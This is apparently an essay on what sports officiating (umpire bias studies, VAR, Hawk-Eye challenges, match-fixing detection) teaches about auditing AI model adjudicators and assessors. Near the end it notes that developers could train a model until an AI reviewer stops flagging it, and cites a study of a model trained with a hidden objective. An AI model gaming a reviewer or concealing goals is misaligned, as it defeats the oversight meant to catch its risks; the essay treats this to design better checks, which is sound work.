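The favouritism appeared where umpires had the most discretion and the least scrutiny. It affected pitches at the edge of the zone but not obvious ones. It showed up at poorly attended games and was absent from pitches that could end a batter's turn. Minority pitchers seem to have noticed, and they threw more often through the middle of the zone, where the umpire has little choice but the ball is easier to hit. This made their statistics worse, so even a small bias in the calls could do larger indirect damage.

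However, the negative numbers in the last column are odd. If cameras only removed a bias, the effect of a match should fall to zero. Either the umpires overcorrected or the estimates are less precise than they look.

Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, used records from 1997 to 2008 and found little evidence of bias, with or without cameras. Studies like these give each pitcher a baseline because some pitchers throw more strikes than others, and they traced most of the disagreement to whether each pitcher had one baseline or two. The cameras had no significant effect on favouritism with one baseline per pitcher, but they did with separate baselines for parks with and without cameras. The baseball researcher Phil Birnbaum was also unconvinced by the original study, as he explains in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*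 (2010).

That result is too fragile to support the case for monitoring. Firmer evidence shows that umpires became more accurate once the league tracked every pitch. By FanGraphs' count, their accuracy rose 13 percentage points on pitches inside the zone and seven on pitches outside it between 2008 and 2025. Training and the arrival of younger umpires may have contributed, and no parks without cameras remain for comparison.

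### What publicity did to NBA referees

In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers (2010) looked for a similar bias in basketball, where three referees work each game. Black and white players tend to have different roles on the court, so a difference in their fouls would not by itself show bias. Price and Wolfers therefore tested whether the gap changed with the race of the referees, and found that it did in the seasons from 1991 to 2002. A player received 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes from a crew entirely of the other race than from a crew entirely of his own, a difference of about 4% of the average. Wolfers told ESPN that single-race crews could change the outcome of 3.4% of games, or roughly three games per team in a season.

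The NBA rejected the study when it became public in May 2007. Its main objection was that Price and Wolfers knew which crew had worked a game but not which referee had called each foul. The league had that information, and its consultant, the Segal Company, said it had examined more than 155,000 calls by individual referees in 3,482 games. The league said Segal had found no evidence of bias. After seeing the analysis, Wolfers replied in *Understanding the NBA Analysis* that its statistics contradicted the league's description of them. CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees* reports that three outside experts consulted by The New York Times thought the academics had the stronger argument.

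Records of individual calls are better data in principle. But the league owned the records, refused to share them with Price and Wolfers, and hired the analysts, so outsiders had little reason to accept its conclusion.

The argument drew front-page and television coverage of referees' racial bias, and that publicity created a natural experiment. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) added newer seasons to the data.

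| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of the other race |
|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (the original study) | 0.182 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 |

The bias persisted in new data from the middle period, so it was probably not a statistical fluke. The fall afterwards is less certain, because the estimate of 0.230 (standard error 0.130) is significant only at the 10% level and there was no comparison group of referees who missed the news. A betting scandal involving the referee Tim Donaghy also broke in July 2007, which gave everyone in the profession a second reason to expect scrutiny.

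Pope and colleagues looked for signs that the league had deliberately caused the change. Of 66 regular referees, 55 stayed, and those who left had been no more biased than the rest. The share of mixed-race crews hardly changed. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or altered training or incentives. In 2014 the researchers concluded that individual referees had probably corrected themselves. They were more cautious in the published version (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018), which lists pressure from the league and changes in players' behaviour as other possible explanations.

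This case is useful for AI because outsiders found the bias using public records, and it then shrank without anyone being fired. Outsiders could not find bias this way in an adjudicator that kept its individual rulings secret.

### Figure skating hides its judges' names

Figure skating tried secrecy after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Five of the nine judges ranked the Russian pair, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze, above the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, which gave the Russians the gold medal. Sikharulidze had stumbled on a landing, while the Canadians had skated cleanly. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then told other officials that the head of her federation, Didier Gailhaguet, had pressed her to vote for the Russians, allegedly in exchange for Russian support for a French couple in the ice dance. Le Gougne later withdrew this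 account, and Gailhaguet denied it. The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's world body, suspended both for three years, and the Canadians received gold medals too.

In figure skating, national federations chose the judges, who therefore depended on their federation for the next trip to a championship. Ski-jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the international federation selects them. In a 2006 paper on winter sports, the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that more biased judges were less likely to get an Olympic assignment in ski jumping but more likely to get one in figure skating. Anyone could study the judges' records in both sports, but a skating federation could treat a record of bias as a reason to choose a judge.

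The ISU left that power with the federations. Instead, from the 2002/03 season, it published marks without saying which judge had given which, and it counted only a random selection of the panel's marks. A new points system followed in 2004. The argument for anonymity was that a deal between judges is hard to enforce if neither side can check that the other kept it, and that a federation would find it harder to punish a judge for an honest mark.

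Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to monitor the judges, and it was unclear which effect would be larger. Zitzewitz could no longer compare individual judges, but he could still see who sat on each panel, so he compared skaters' results with and without a compatriot on the panel. This comparison captures both the compatriot's own favouritism and any votes the compatriot obtained from others. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), he reported that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel had grown slightly since the reform.

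The new points system began at almost the same time as anonymity, so the comparison doesn't show whether either one caused the increase. But it is evidence against the claim that anonymity was solving the problem. The ISU ended anonymity in 2016 and put judges' names back beside their marks. Two years later it suspended two Chinese judges, Chen Weiguang and Huang Feng, for favouring Chinese skaters at the Pyeongchang Olympics. Spectators could check the case against the published marks.

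An AI adjudicator would face a similar choice if a panel of experts voted on each ruling. Panellists might want anonymity because they hope to work for a developer one day or fear its lawyers. But the developer will often know who sat in the meetings, in which case leaving names out of the public record mostly hides panellists' identities from everyone else. As a compromise, the adjudicator could give each panellist a permanent code and publish every vote under it. Researchers could then see if a panellist had never voted against a certain developer, and ask the adjudicator to explain. With only a few panellists, though, people would soon work out which code belonged to whom.

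### Grading judges against one another

No camera can measure a gymnast's elegance, so Hugues Mercier and Sandro Heiniger used judges' own marks to grade them. *Judging the Judges* (2018), their paper on international gymnastics, uses the median of the panel's marks as the benchmark for most routines, since one eccentric judge can't move it very far.

Their main improvement concerns the comparison. Judges agree closely about excellent routines and less closely about poor ones, where there are more faults to count. An error of 0.3 points is therefore more serious for an excellent routine. If a judge gives a mark *s*, the benchmark is *c*, and judges' marks for routines of that quality typically vary by σ(*c*), then the judge's marking score is

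*m* = (*s* − *c*) / σ(*c*).

Suppose that marks typically vary by 0.15 points for an excellent routine and 0.4 for a poor one. A judge whose mark is 0.3 too high gets *m* = 2 for the excellent routine and 0.75 for the poor one. The judge's overall grade is the square root of the average squared *m* over many routines. Comparing the judge's scores for compatriots with those for everyone else measures national bias. Mercier and Heiniger found large differences between the best and worst judges on both measures.

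An AI adjudicator could apply the same method to assessors who read the same transcripts. It would penalise an assessor lightly for disagreeing with colleagues about a borderline answer, and heavily for passing an answer that everybody else thought dangerous. However, the method can't detect an error that the whole panel shares. If every assessor learned the job at the same two companies, the median would reflect whatever those companies had taught them to overlook, and the method would penalise the one assessor who noticed it.

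### What could grade an AI adjudicator

People who already assess AI systems for businesses have no common benchmark. Shea Brown of the firm BABL AI said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that there are "no hard standards" for sufficient testing, and that clients can't tell from outside which assessors are competent. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said she always has to help the client define what a good result would be. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular tests of assessors' competence, peer review and published disciplinary outcomes. These measures are sensible, but each requires a way to recognise a bad assessment.

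One way to grade an adjudicator's rulings is by what happens afterward. A catastrophe would discredit an approval, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the approval was right. If a badly protected model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, 99 out of 100 wrong approvals would look fine after the first year. Smaller incidents, such as the theft of a model or a published trick for getting past a filter, should be more frequent. The adjudicator could forecast these before release, and a grader could score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose adjudicators forecast whether someone will publish a trick within six months, and someone does. An adjudicator that said 20% gets a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64, and one that said 70% gets 0.3² = 0.09. This method works only for models that developers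 release.

A second body could also repeat the assessment, as the Under Secretary could require under the FRONTIER Act. If two IVOs study the same version of a model and reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong, and the government knows which assessments to examine. Agreement is less informative, since two IVOs that use the same tests will tend to miss the same faults. The second IVO should at least start its assessment without seeing the first one's conclusions.

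Planted test cases come closest to baseball's cameras, because the examiner knows the answer in advance. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A government examiner could test IVOs this way before licensing them. But an IVO that knows it is being tested will try hard and has no client to protect, so the result would measure its skill but not its willingness to report bad news.

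To measure that willingness, the examiner would have to hide the planted cases in ordinary work. Transcripts would be easier to disguise than a whole model, which people who spend months at the developer would probably recognize as planted. The examiner could mix a few dozen transcripts with known answers into the thousands that an IVO reads, and see whether it passed more of the dangerous ones when they seemed to come from a paying client. This would not test the hardest part of an IVO's job, deciding whether a model's benefits are worth its risks, because no examiner has the answer to that.

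### How many decisions a fair grade needs

Suppose Congress wants to know whether IVOs that developers choose make more mistakes than IVOs that a clearinghouse assigns. The number of decisions needed from each group is roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average error rate and *d* is the difference to be detected. The 16 comes from the usual conventions, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does.

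If one group is wrong 60% of the time and the other 40%, then *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, and each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.04 = 100 decisions. If six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and each IVO reports twice a year, the minimum in the bill, there would be 12 reports a year. The 200 reports needed for both groups would then take nearly 17 years to collect, but the bill requires developers and IVOs to keep their unredacted reports and supporting materials for only five years.

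Those error rates are very high, and more realistic ones don't shorten the wait much. Distinguishing groups that err 10% and 30% of the time takes 128 reports in total, or almost 11 years. Halving the difference between the groups makes the wait four times as long. These figures also depend on somebody being able to tell which reports were wrong.

A baseball umpire makes about 150 ball-strike calls in a game, but small biases are still hard to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.25 percentage points in called strikes, the figure for white pitchers in parks without cameras, would take about 570,000 calls in each group. Tainsky and colleagues counted only about 2,550 pitches between 2004 and 2008 on which a black umpire made the call for a black pitcher. Much of the argument over racial bias in baseball depends on groups this small.

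An AI adjudicator could shorten the wait by grading the smaller judgements inside each report. If each report contained 50 gradable judgements, 12 reports would supply 600 a year. An assessor who is lenient about one answer will probably be lenient about similar ones, so the 600 would count as fewer independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula for reviewers who share blind spots gives 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5 independent judgements per report. Twelve reports would then supply about 102 a year, and Congress would have its answer in two years.

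### Losing a licence over one wrong verdict

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, already includes one harsh form of grading. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its advice.

This is well designed in one respect, because the government can act once it finds that the precautions were inadequate, without waiting for a disaster. But to prove an IVO wrong, the Under Secretary would have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks again and defend the result, with advice from expert panels if the regulations provide for them. Unless something had gone visibly wrong, it would be the Under Secretary's opinion against the IVO's.

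The rule also makes no allowance for care. An IVO that used the best available tests has no defence if it missed a weakness nobody could have found, while a careless IVO keeps its licence until someone discovers a mistake. Suppose a careful IVO is wrong in 5% of its reports and a careless one in 20%, and the government discovers one in ten of the wrong reports. Over 12 reports, the careful IVO would have about a 6% chance of losing its licence and the careless one about 21%. If the government discovered every wrong report, the careless IVO would almost certainly lose its licence, but nearly half of careful IVOs would too.

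IVOs would also adapt, as the umpires did. Under this rule, an IVO is safest if its report lists every conceivable weakness and recommends a remedy for each, because anything that fails later will already be in the report. Developers would then receive long lists in which the urgent items were hard to find. An IVO's wish to keep its client would push it to be less strict, but the two pressures might not balance at the right level of strictness. Second assessments could help by checking whether an IVO ranked the weaknesses sensibly, as well as whether it mentioned them.

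The Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke a licence because the penalty is so severe. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one would leave the other two to take on its clients at short notice. Football has milder penalties, such as moving a referee who does badly to a lower division for a few weeks. A clearinghouse could similarly assign fewer developers to IVOs that do poorly on planted cases and second assessments, and keep revocation for dishonesty or repeated failure.

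## What video and tracking review changes

Unlike grades issued after a match, review during the match can change the result. Sports have designed this review in three quite different ways.

### Who asks for a review, and who decides

In football, the video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays of every goal, penalty decision and straight red card without anyone having to request it, and most checks end without any change. If the VAR sees a clear and obvious error on a matter of position, such as whether a player was offside, the VAR normally tells the referee the answer. If the error concerns a foul, the referee usually watches the replay on a screen beside the pitch and decides again.

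*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2021), by Jochim Spitz and co-authors, covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, between four and five a match, and the median check took 22 seconds. About one check in twelve led to a formal review. The median review took 15 seconds when the VAR supplied the answer and 62 seconds when the referee went to the screen.

Tennis let players choose which calls to review. From 2006, a player at a top tournament could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show where the ball had landed. Players could make only a few unsuccessful challenges in each set.

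Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement for balls and strikes in 2026, described in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). The umpire makes the call, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge it, which they must do immediately by tapping their head. The tracking system then shows everyone where the pitch went, and its ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. In the league's 2025 trials, a challenge took about 14 seconds.

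Under full automation the machine makes the first call, so there is nothing to review and no delay. Korea's top baseball league has automated every ball-strike call since 2024, and most big tennis tournaments have dropped their line judges. But people may stop watching for mistakes. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator accidentally switched off part of the line-calling system. The system missed three calls in one game, and the umpire had to order a point replayed.

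### How much VAR corrects

Spitz and his co-authors report that accuracy rose from 92.1% for referees' initial decisions to 98.3% after VAR. In 1,000 such decisions, errors would fall from 79 to 17.

That is a large improvement, but people had to judge which decisions were correct. Video largely settles offside decisions, but the "correct" decision on a foul is the opinion of reviewers who see much the same replays as the VAR. Those reviewers will tend to agree with the VAR even when both are wrong, so 98.3% is probably too high. The comparison also takes referees' first decisions as given, though referees may decide differently when they know a colleague is checking.

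VAR seems to have had a weaker effect on home bias. Lee and colleagues report that football studies found it reduced home bias but did not eliminate it. Studies that measure home bias by yellow cards or added time could easily find no effect, because VAR does not review ordinary yellow cards or the length of added time.

The threshold for intervening is another reason to expect a modest effect. Suppose the home crowd's shouting leads a referee to give a doubtful penalty, and the VAR thinks there is a 60% chance that the decision is wrong. That is not a clear and obvious error, so the penalty stands. At the other end, a visiting player goes down under identical contact, the crowd stays quiet, and the referee lets play continue. The VAR thinks there is a 40% chance that this decision is wrong, so it stands too. The home team is still a penalty better off, although the VAR followed the rules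 both times.

Crowd noise most strongly influences doubtful decisions, which are the ones that a high threshold for overturning calls leaves in place. The crowd may also influence the review itself, because referees made two-thirds of the reviewed decisions in the 2,195 matches at a screen inside the stadium.

Baseball's older video review, which covers questions such as whether a runner reached base in time, also favours the first call. Associated Press' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls* reports that teams challenged 1,261 calls in one recent season. Replay officials overturned 633, confirmed 240, and let the other 388, nearly a third, stand because the evidence was inconclusive. Some of those 388 calls were presumably wrong, but the opposite rulings would have stood too.

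Without a high threshold, a VAR would often replace the referee's opinion with another that was no better, and the match would stop more often. But the more a sport defers to the first decision, the more it depends on the first official being unbiased.

### Was it out, and was it a foul?

Hawk-Eye can settle whether a tennis ball was out because the answer depends only on the ball's position. Its average error is 3.6 millimetres, about 5% of the ball's 67-millimetre width. A foul in football depends on whether a challenge was careless, reckless or used excessive force, and a camera cannot measure whether a player was careless.

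Replays can also mislead referees. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues showed referees fouls at normal speed and in slow motion. Slow motion made the referees choose harsher punishments but didn't clearly improve their ability to recognise a foul. A replay can show who touched whom, but slowing it down may make a clumsy tackle look deliberate.

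Even a factual question needs a definition before an instrument can answer it. Baseball's rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional space whose height depends on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, it runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, that is about 19 to 39 inches above the ground. The league first tried a zone closer to the rulebook, but players found its calls unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the rectangle to match what they were used to. The machine applies the definition very consistently, but people chose it, and another choice would have turned some balls into strikes.

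### What players leave unchallenged

Players challenged 10,557 calls in baseball's 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and Blum reports that the system overturned 5,686 of them. Because players challenge the calls they think are wrong, the 54% success rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall.

A better measure of the system is how many errors it leaves uncorrected. At their 2025 error rate, umpires would miss about 11 of the roughly 150 calls in a game. Players got about 2.3 calls a game overturned, roughly a fifth as many. The comparison is rough because the league redefined the zone in 2026 and umpires probably improved.

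Lee and colleagues measured the gap more directly, using 8,447 challenges up to late August. On pitches one to three inches on the wrong side of the line, where the system would have overturned the call and the team had a challenge left, the batting side challenged only about 19% to 30% of the errors and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Running low on challenges seemed to matter little. Players' decisions followed the information they had at the time more closely than the pitch's exact position, which they couldn't see. This doesn't fully explain why so many errors went unchallenged.

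Catchers, who have the best view from directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. Players may become more selective when more is at stake. Blum (2026) reports in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* that batters' success rate rose to 57% and the overall rate to 59% in the first 25 playoff games.

### Evidence from Centre Court

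Review can also change the calls officials make in the first place. The best evidence is *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), a study of tennis umpires before and after players gained the right to challenge calls.

Tournaments tested Hawk-Eye before allowing challenges, so it recorded where balls landed in matches where players couldn't use it to overturn a call. The researchers compared seven tournaments without challenges to 28 with them, all between 2005 and 2008. The sample covers 698 men's matches and about 474,000 bounces. Nobody had recorded the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the umpire must have called it in. For the tournaments with challenges, they used challenge records to recover the original calls.

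Umpires became more willing to call close balls in. For balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, the share they called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. As a result, their error rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%, but they made fewer errors on balls that were just in.

The raw figures for all balls within 100 millimetres of a line separate this change from the corrections that Hawk-Eye made afterwards.

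| Errors per 100 close calls | Without challenges | With challenges, first call | With challenges, final call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called it in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Ball was in, umpire called it out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

The total number of first-call errors fell in the raw data, but the evidence that challenges caused this is weak. After adjustment for differences between the matches, the estimated fall was 1.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On the closest serves, the umpires' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that umpires shifted from one kind of error to the other.

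Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a reversal. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge ends the point. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play stops, and nobody can know how the point would have ended. After a successful challenge, the umpire then has to choose between replaying the point and awarding it to the challenger, often in front of an angry player and a noisy crowd. Umpires who want to avoid this embarrassment will call doubtful balls in. In the first version of the paper, they estimated that challenges made umpires care roughly twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out as about wrongly calling one in.

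A revised version from November 2026 treats shame as only one possible explanation. Umpires may also have learned from the replays or worried about their reputations. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

The pattern of corrections gives some support to the original account. Challenges corrected 33.8% of balls wrongly called in but only 21.6% of balls wrongly called out. Umpires who only wanted fewer reversals should therefore have called more balls out, but they called more balls in. This suggests that they cared more about how unpleasant a reversal was than about how likely it was. After a challenge exposed an error, umpires shifted their later calls in that match away from that kind of error, and they shifted further if they had wrongly called a ball out.

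The study was not randomised. Nearly all the tournaments without challenges took place before those with them, and the data don't identify the umpires. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

In 2026, baseball umpires called 33% to 51% fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone, depending on the type of pitch, but did not generally improve on pitches just inside it. Lee and colleagues found that umpires had moved their boundary without becoming more consistent about it. The new definition of the zone and the stricter grading that began in 2025 could each explain some of this. After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls for the rest of the game, but the adjustment had disappeared by the next game.

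Before 2026, umpires favoured batters with several All-Star selections by giving them a smaller strike zone than other batters. That difference became much smaller in 2026. An adjudicator might similarly give a famous developer the benefit of the doubt, and the prospect of a public reversal could discourage this.

### What a repeat test can settle in AI

An AI adjudicator's ruling will contain both kinds of question. In the case of the pathogen filter that failed in 9 of 20 attempts, these are close to line calls:

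- whether the developer tested the same version of the model that it plans to release
- whether it ran every test its framework requires
- how often the filter fails on an agreed set of requests

A reviewer can answer the first two questions from logs, as long as the developer could not have edited them. Repeating the test can help the reviewer answer the third, though 20 attempts give only a rough estimate. Nine failures in 20 are consistent with a true failure rate from about 26% to 66%. If the filter failed in 180 of 400 attempts, the range would shrink to roughly 40% to 50%, and the reviewer could say with some confidence whether the filter met a limit of 35%.

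Whether 35% was a sensible limit depends on how much harm a leaked answer could do, what other safeguards exist and how much benefit would justify the remaining risk, so no number of attempts can settle the question. Deciding whether a particular answer counts as a failure is partly a question of fact and partly a judgment, since experts may disagree about whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

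The adjudicator should therefore publish its findings of fact separately from its judgment, so that reviewers can apply a different standard to each. They should correct a factual finding whenever a better test contradicts it, as baseball's tracking system does. For the judgment, overturning only clear and obvious errors would be quick, but it would preserve any leniency in the original ruling. A second panel could instead read the same evidence and vote before learning what the first panel decided. This would take weeks rather than seconds, but few releases are too urgent to wait that long. If the two panels disagreed, somebody would still have to choose between them, but everyone would know that the case was doubtful.

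### Who should be able to challenge a ruling

Tennis and baseball can leave review to the players because each side will challenge errors that hurt it. An AI developer has no opposing team to challenge a wrong approval, so someone besides the developer needs the right to challenge one.

A rival developer has the expertise to bring challenges and may gain from delaying a competitor, which makes it an active but unreliable challenger. It might also hold back to protect its own next release. To make a good case, it would need to see confidential details of the other company's model. Letting rivals submit evidence, such as a trick that gets past the filter, would provide most of the benefit without giving them those details.

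Like catchers in baseball, the developer's staff have the closest view, and they may know that a test omitted the model's most dangerous capability. They also have the most to lose, so they would need to be able to challenge confidentially and be protected from dismissal. The adjudicator's junior evaluators should have the same right, since they would know if a manager had softened their findings.

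The government can act for the public, which will rarely know enough to challenge anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time. But government officials may be poor at guessing where the errors are. In the baseball season with 1,261 team challenges, umpires also started 173 reviews themselves, and 20% of these changed the call, compared with 50% of the teams' challenges. The two sets covered different situations, so these figures may overstate how much better teams are at spotting errors. A government that wanted a lenient ruling might also choose not to order a further assessment.

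None of these parties will challenge an error they don't notice, and baseball players leave many errors unchallenged even though the play happens in front of them. Some reviews should therefore start automatically, as VAR checks do. The adjudicator could send a second panel every approval of a model above a certain capability level and a random sample of the rest.

### Rationing challenges

Unlimited challenges would let a developer wear down the adjudicator. Baseball's rule offers a way to think about the limit. Suppose a successful challenge is worth *G* to the challenger, a failed one costs *C*, and the chance of success is *p*. A challenge is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

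*p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

In baseball, *C* is the value of having that challenge later in the game. An earlier study cited by Lee and colleagues found that tennis players used their challenges close to optimally.

For a developer, *G* could be very large. If an earlier release is worth $50 million and a failed challenge costs a $1 million fee, the developer should challenge whenever its chance of success is above 2%. The fee would have to be about $17 million to deter challenges with less than a 25% chance. Limiting the number of challenges would work better than a fee. For example, a developer could have two challenges per release and lose one only when a challenge fails. A developer with good grounds could then challenge many findings, while one that was only stalling would soon run out of challenges.

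The same fee would silence everyone else. If an employee personally values stopping a dangerous release at $10,000 and would lose $100,000 in future earnings if the challenge failed, challenging is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 91%. For staff, *C* should be as small as possible, and the adjudicator can filter out weak complaints by reading them.

### Would fear of reversal make an adjudicator lenient?

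Calling a ball out stops play, and tennis umpires responded to review by letting play continue more often. Refusing a release similarly stops a model, so the equivalent response from an AI adjudicator would be to approve more releases.

The effect would depend heavily on who could challenge a ruling. If a wrong approval did ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the tennis figures applied to an adjudicator's rulings, the harm per 100 rulings without review would be 10 × 5.61 + 8.28 = 64.4. With challenges from both sides, it would fall to 10 × 4.10 + 4.92 = 45.9.

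Now suppose only the developer can challenge, so nobody corrects the wrong approvals. These stay at 6.19, and the harm is 10 × 6.19 + 4.92 = 66.8. Total errors fall from 13.9 to 11.1 per 100 rulings, but the public is worse off than with no review. The result could be even worse in practice, because an adjudicator that faced reversal only for refusals would have an even stronger reason to approve.

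Fear of reversal might also make an adjudicator stricter. In tennis, umpires avoided the error that was messier to put right. In AI, that error would probably be a wrong approval. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the developer releases its model a few weeks late, but overturning an approval may force the developer to withdraw a product that millions of people use. If the developer has already published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. An adjudicator that expected regular review of its approvals might therefore refuse doubtful models to avoid the embarrassment of a reversal.

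Whether review made adjudicators more lenient or stricter would depend on how often each kind of ruling was reviewed. Most current proposals give developers clearer rights to object than they give anyone else, which would tend to encourage leniency. Reviewing approvals at least as often as refusals would counteract this. Developers could also release models in stages, starting with a small group of users. Reversing an approval would then cause less disruption, so reviewers would be less reluctant to do it.

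### When the reviewer is an AI model

Adjudicators will probably use AI models to read the thousands of transcripts that a large test produces. Hawk-Eye is a poor guide to how well this will work. Its makers don't play in the tournaments, but an AI reviewer may come from the company under review. The size of Hawk-Eye's errors is also roughly known, while nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI reviewer misjudges a dangerous answer.

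A developer that supplied the reviewer could make it lenient, or could train its next model until the reviewer no longer flagged it. It might be able to train a model this way without owning the reviewer, if it saw enough of the verdicts. In Korean baseball, where the automated system rules on every pitch, teams have used hand signals and numbered grids to tell players where recent pitches had gone, which could help them learn the exact edge of the zone. A developer that received an instant verdict on every transcript could learn the reviewer's limits in the same way.

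A competitor's model would avoid the first problem but have its own conflict of interest. The adjudicator would do better to run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no company could change it between cases, and to withhold some verdicts until the developer had submitted a final version. Open-weight models are some months behind the best models and may miss subtler dangers. The adjudicator could check for this by planting transcripts and having people read a random sample of those the reviewer passed.

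## Detecting match-fixing and corrupt officials

Grading and review can show that a decision was wrong, but not why the official made it. A referee who has taken a bribe can wait for a close penalty decision, the kind that honest referees also get wrong. Proof of match-fixing, which means arranging a match's result or an event within it in advance, therefore has to come from other evidence, usually a bet, a payment or a message.

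### From an odd price to a suspect

Most fixers want to win money from bookmakers, so they have to place bets, and large bets move the odds. Sportradar, a company that sells data and odds to the betting industry, runs the best-known system for detecting these movements and offers it free to sports federations. David Forrest and Ian McHale, academics who evaluated the system in 2015, explain the method in *Using Statistics to Detect Match Fixing in Sport* (2019). A forecasting model calculates what the odds should be at each moment of a match, and a computer compares them with the odds bookmakers offer.

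Suppose two football teams usually produce 2.7 goals in 90 minutes. With 15 minutes left, a simple model expects 2.7 × 15/90 = 0.45 more goals, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.45), or about 36%. A fair bet on another goal would pay about 2.76 times the stake. If the payout drops to 1.6 times the stake, bettors are betting as if the chance were above 60%, perhaps because some of them know a goal is coming.

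Unusual bets may also have an honest reason. The goalkeeper may be limping, one team may need a goal to qualify, or the model may not account for a late change to the line-up. According to Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026), human analysts review every alert with this context in mind. If they find no innocent cause, the sport's investigators or the police can use phones, bank records and witnesses to look for a link between the bettors and the people on the pitch.

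Some fixes hardly affect the main odds. In one case Sportradar describes, the odds on each result stayed stable while several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly staked similar amounts on them within short periods, a pattern that only account records could reveal.

Forrest and McHale considered the approach sound and noted that sports tribunals have accepted its results as evidence. But nobody can measure how many fixes it misses, because nobody has a complete list of fixed matches.

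Sportradar reported 1,116 suspicious matches for 2025, or one in every 709 it monitored, including 618 in football and 233 in basketball. The company compiled these figures from its own data and calls them indicative. They also depend on how good its detection is. Suspicious cricket matches rose from 16 to 59 in a year, which Sportradar attributes partly to better detection. The company says it supported 125 sporting sanctions in 2025, but a success rate can't be calculated from these totals because one match can lead to several sanctions, sometimes years later.

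### Why most alarms can be false

How strongly an alarm indicates fixing depends on the base rate, the share of all matches that are fixed. Suppose 50 of 10,000 matches are fixed, and a test flags 80% of the fixed matches and 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 140 | about 9,860 | 10,000 |

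Only 40 of the 140 flagged matches, or 29%, are fixed. The test rarely flags a clean match, but there are so many clean matches that it still flags more of them than fixed ones.

Investigators can then check the 140 matches for something unrelated to the odds, such as payments to players. If this second check is as accurate as the first, it leaves 32 fixed matches and about one clean one, so 97% of the remaining matches are fixed. This works only if the two checks are independent, so a second look at the same odds would add much less.

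Sportradar flags only about 0.14% of all matches, so its final rate of false alarms must be far below 1%. Even so, we don't know what share of its 1,116 suspicious matches were really fixed. If the company flagged just one in every 2,000 clean matches, about 400 of the 1,116 would be clean.

### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Economists have also looked for cheating in results, without using betting data. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) examined about 32,000 bouts between leading Japanese sumo wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and he moves up the rankings if he wins at least eight and down if he wins fewer. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with three for a typical win, and each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins therefore gains much more by winning than an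 opponent with eight wins gives up by losing, so both can profit from a deal to fix the bout.

If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed their eighth win on the last day won roughly 75% of the time, instead of the expected 50%. If fixing explains the whole difference, half of these bouts were fixed, since an equal mix of even contests and guaranteed wins averages 75%.

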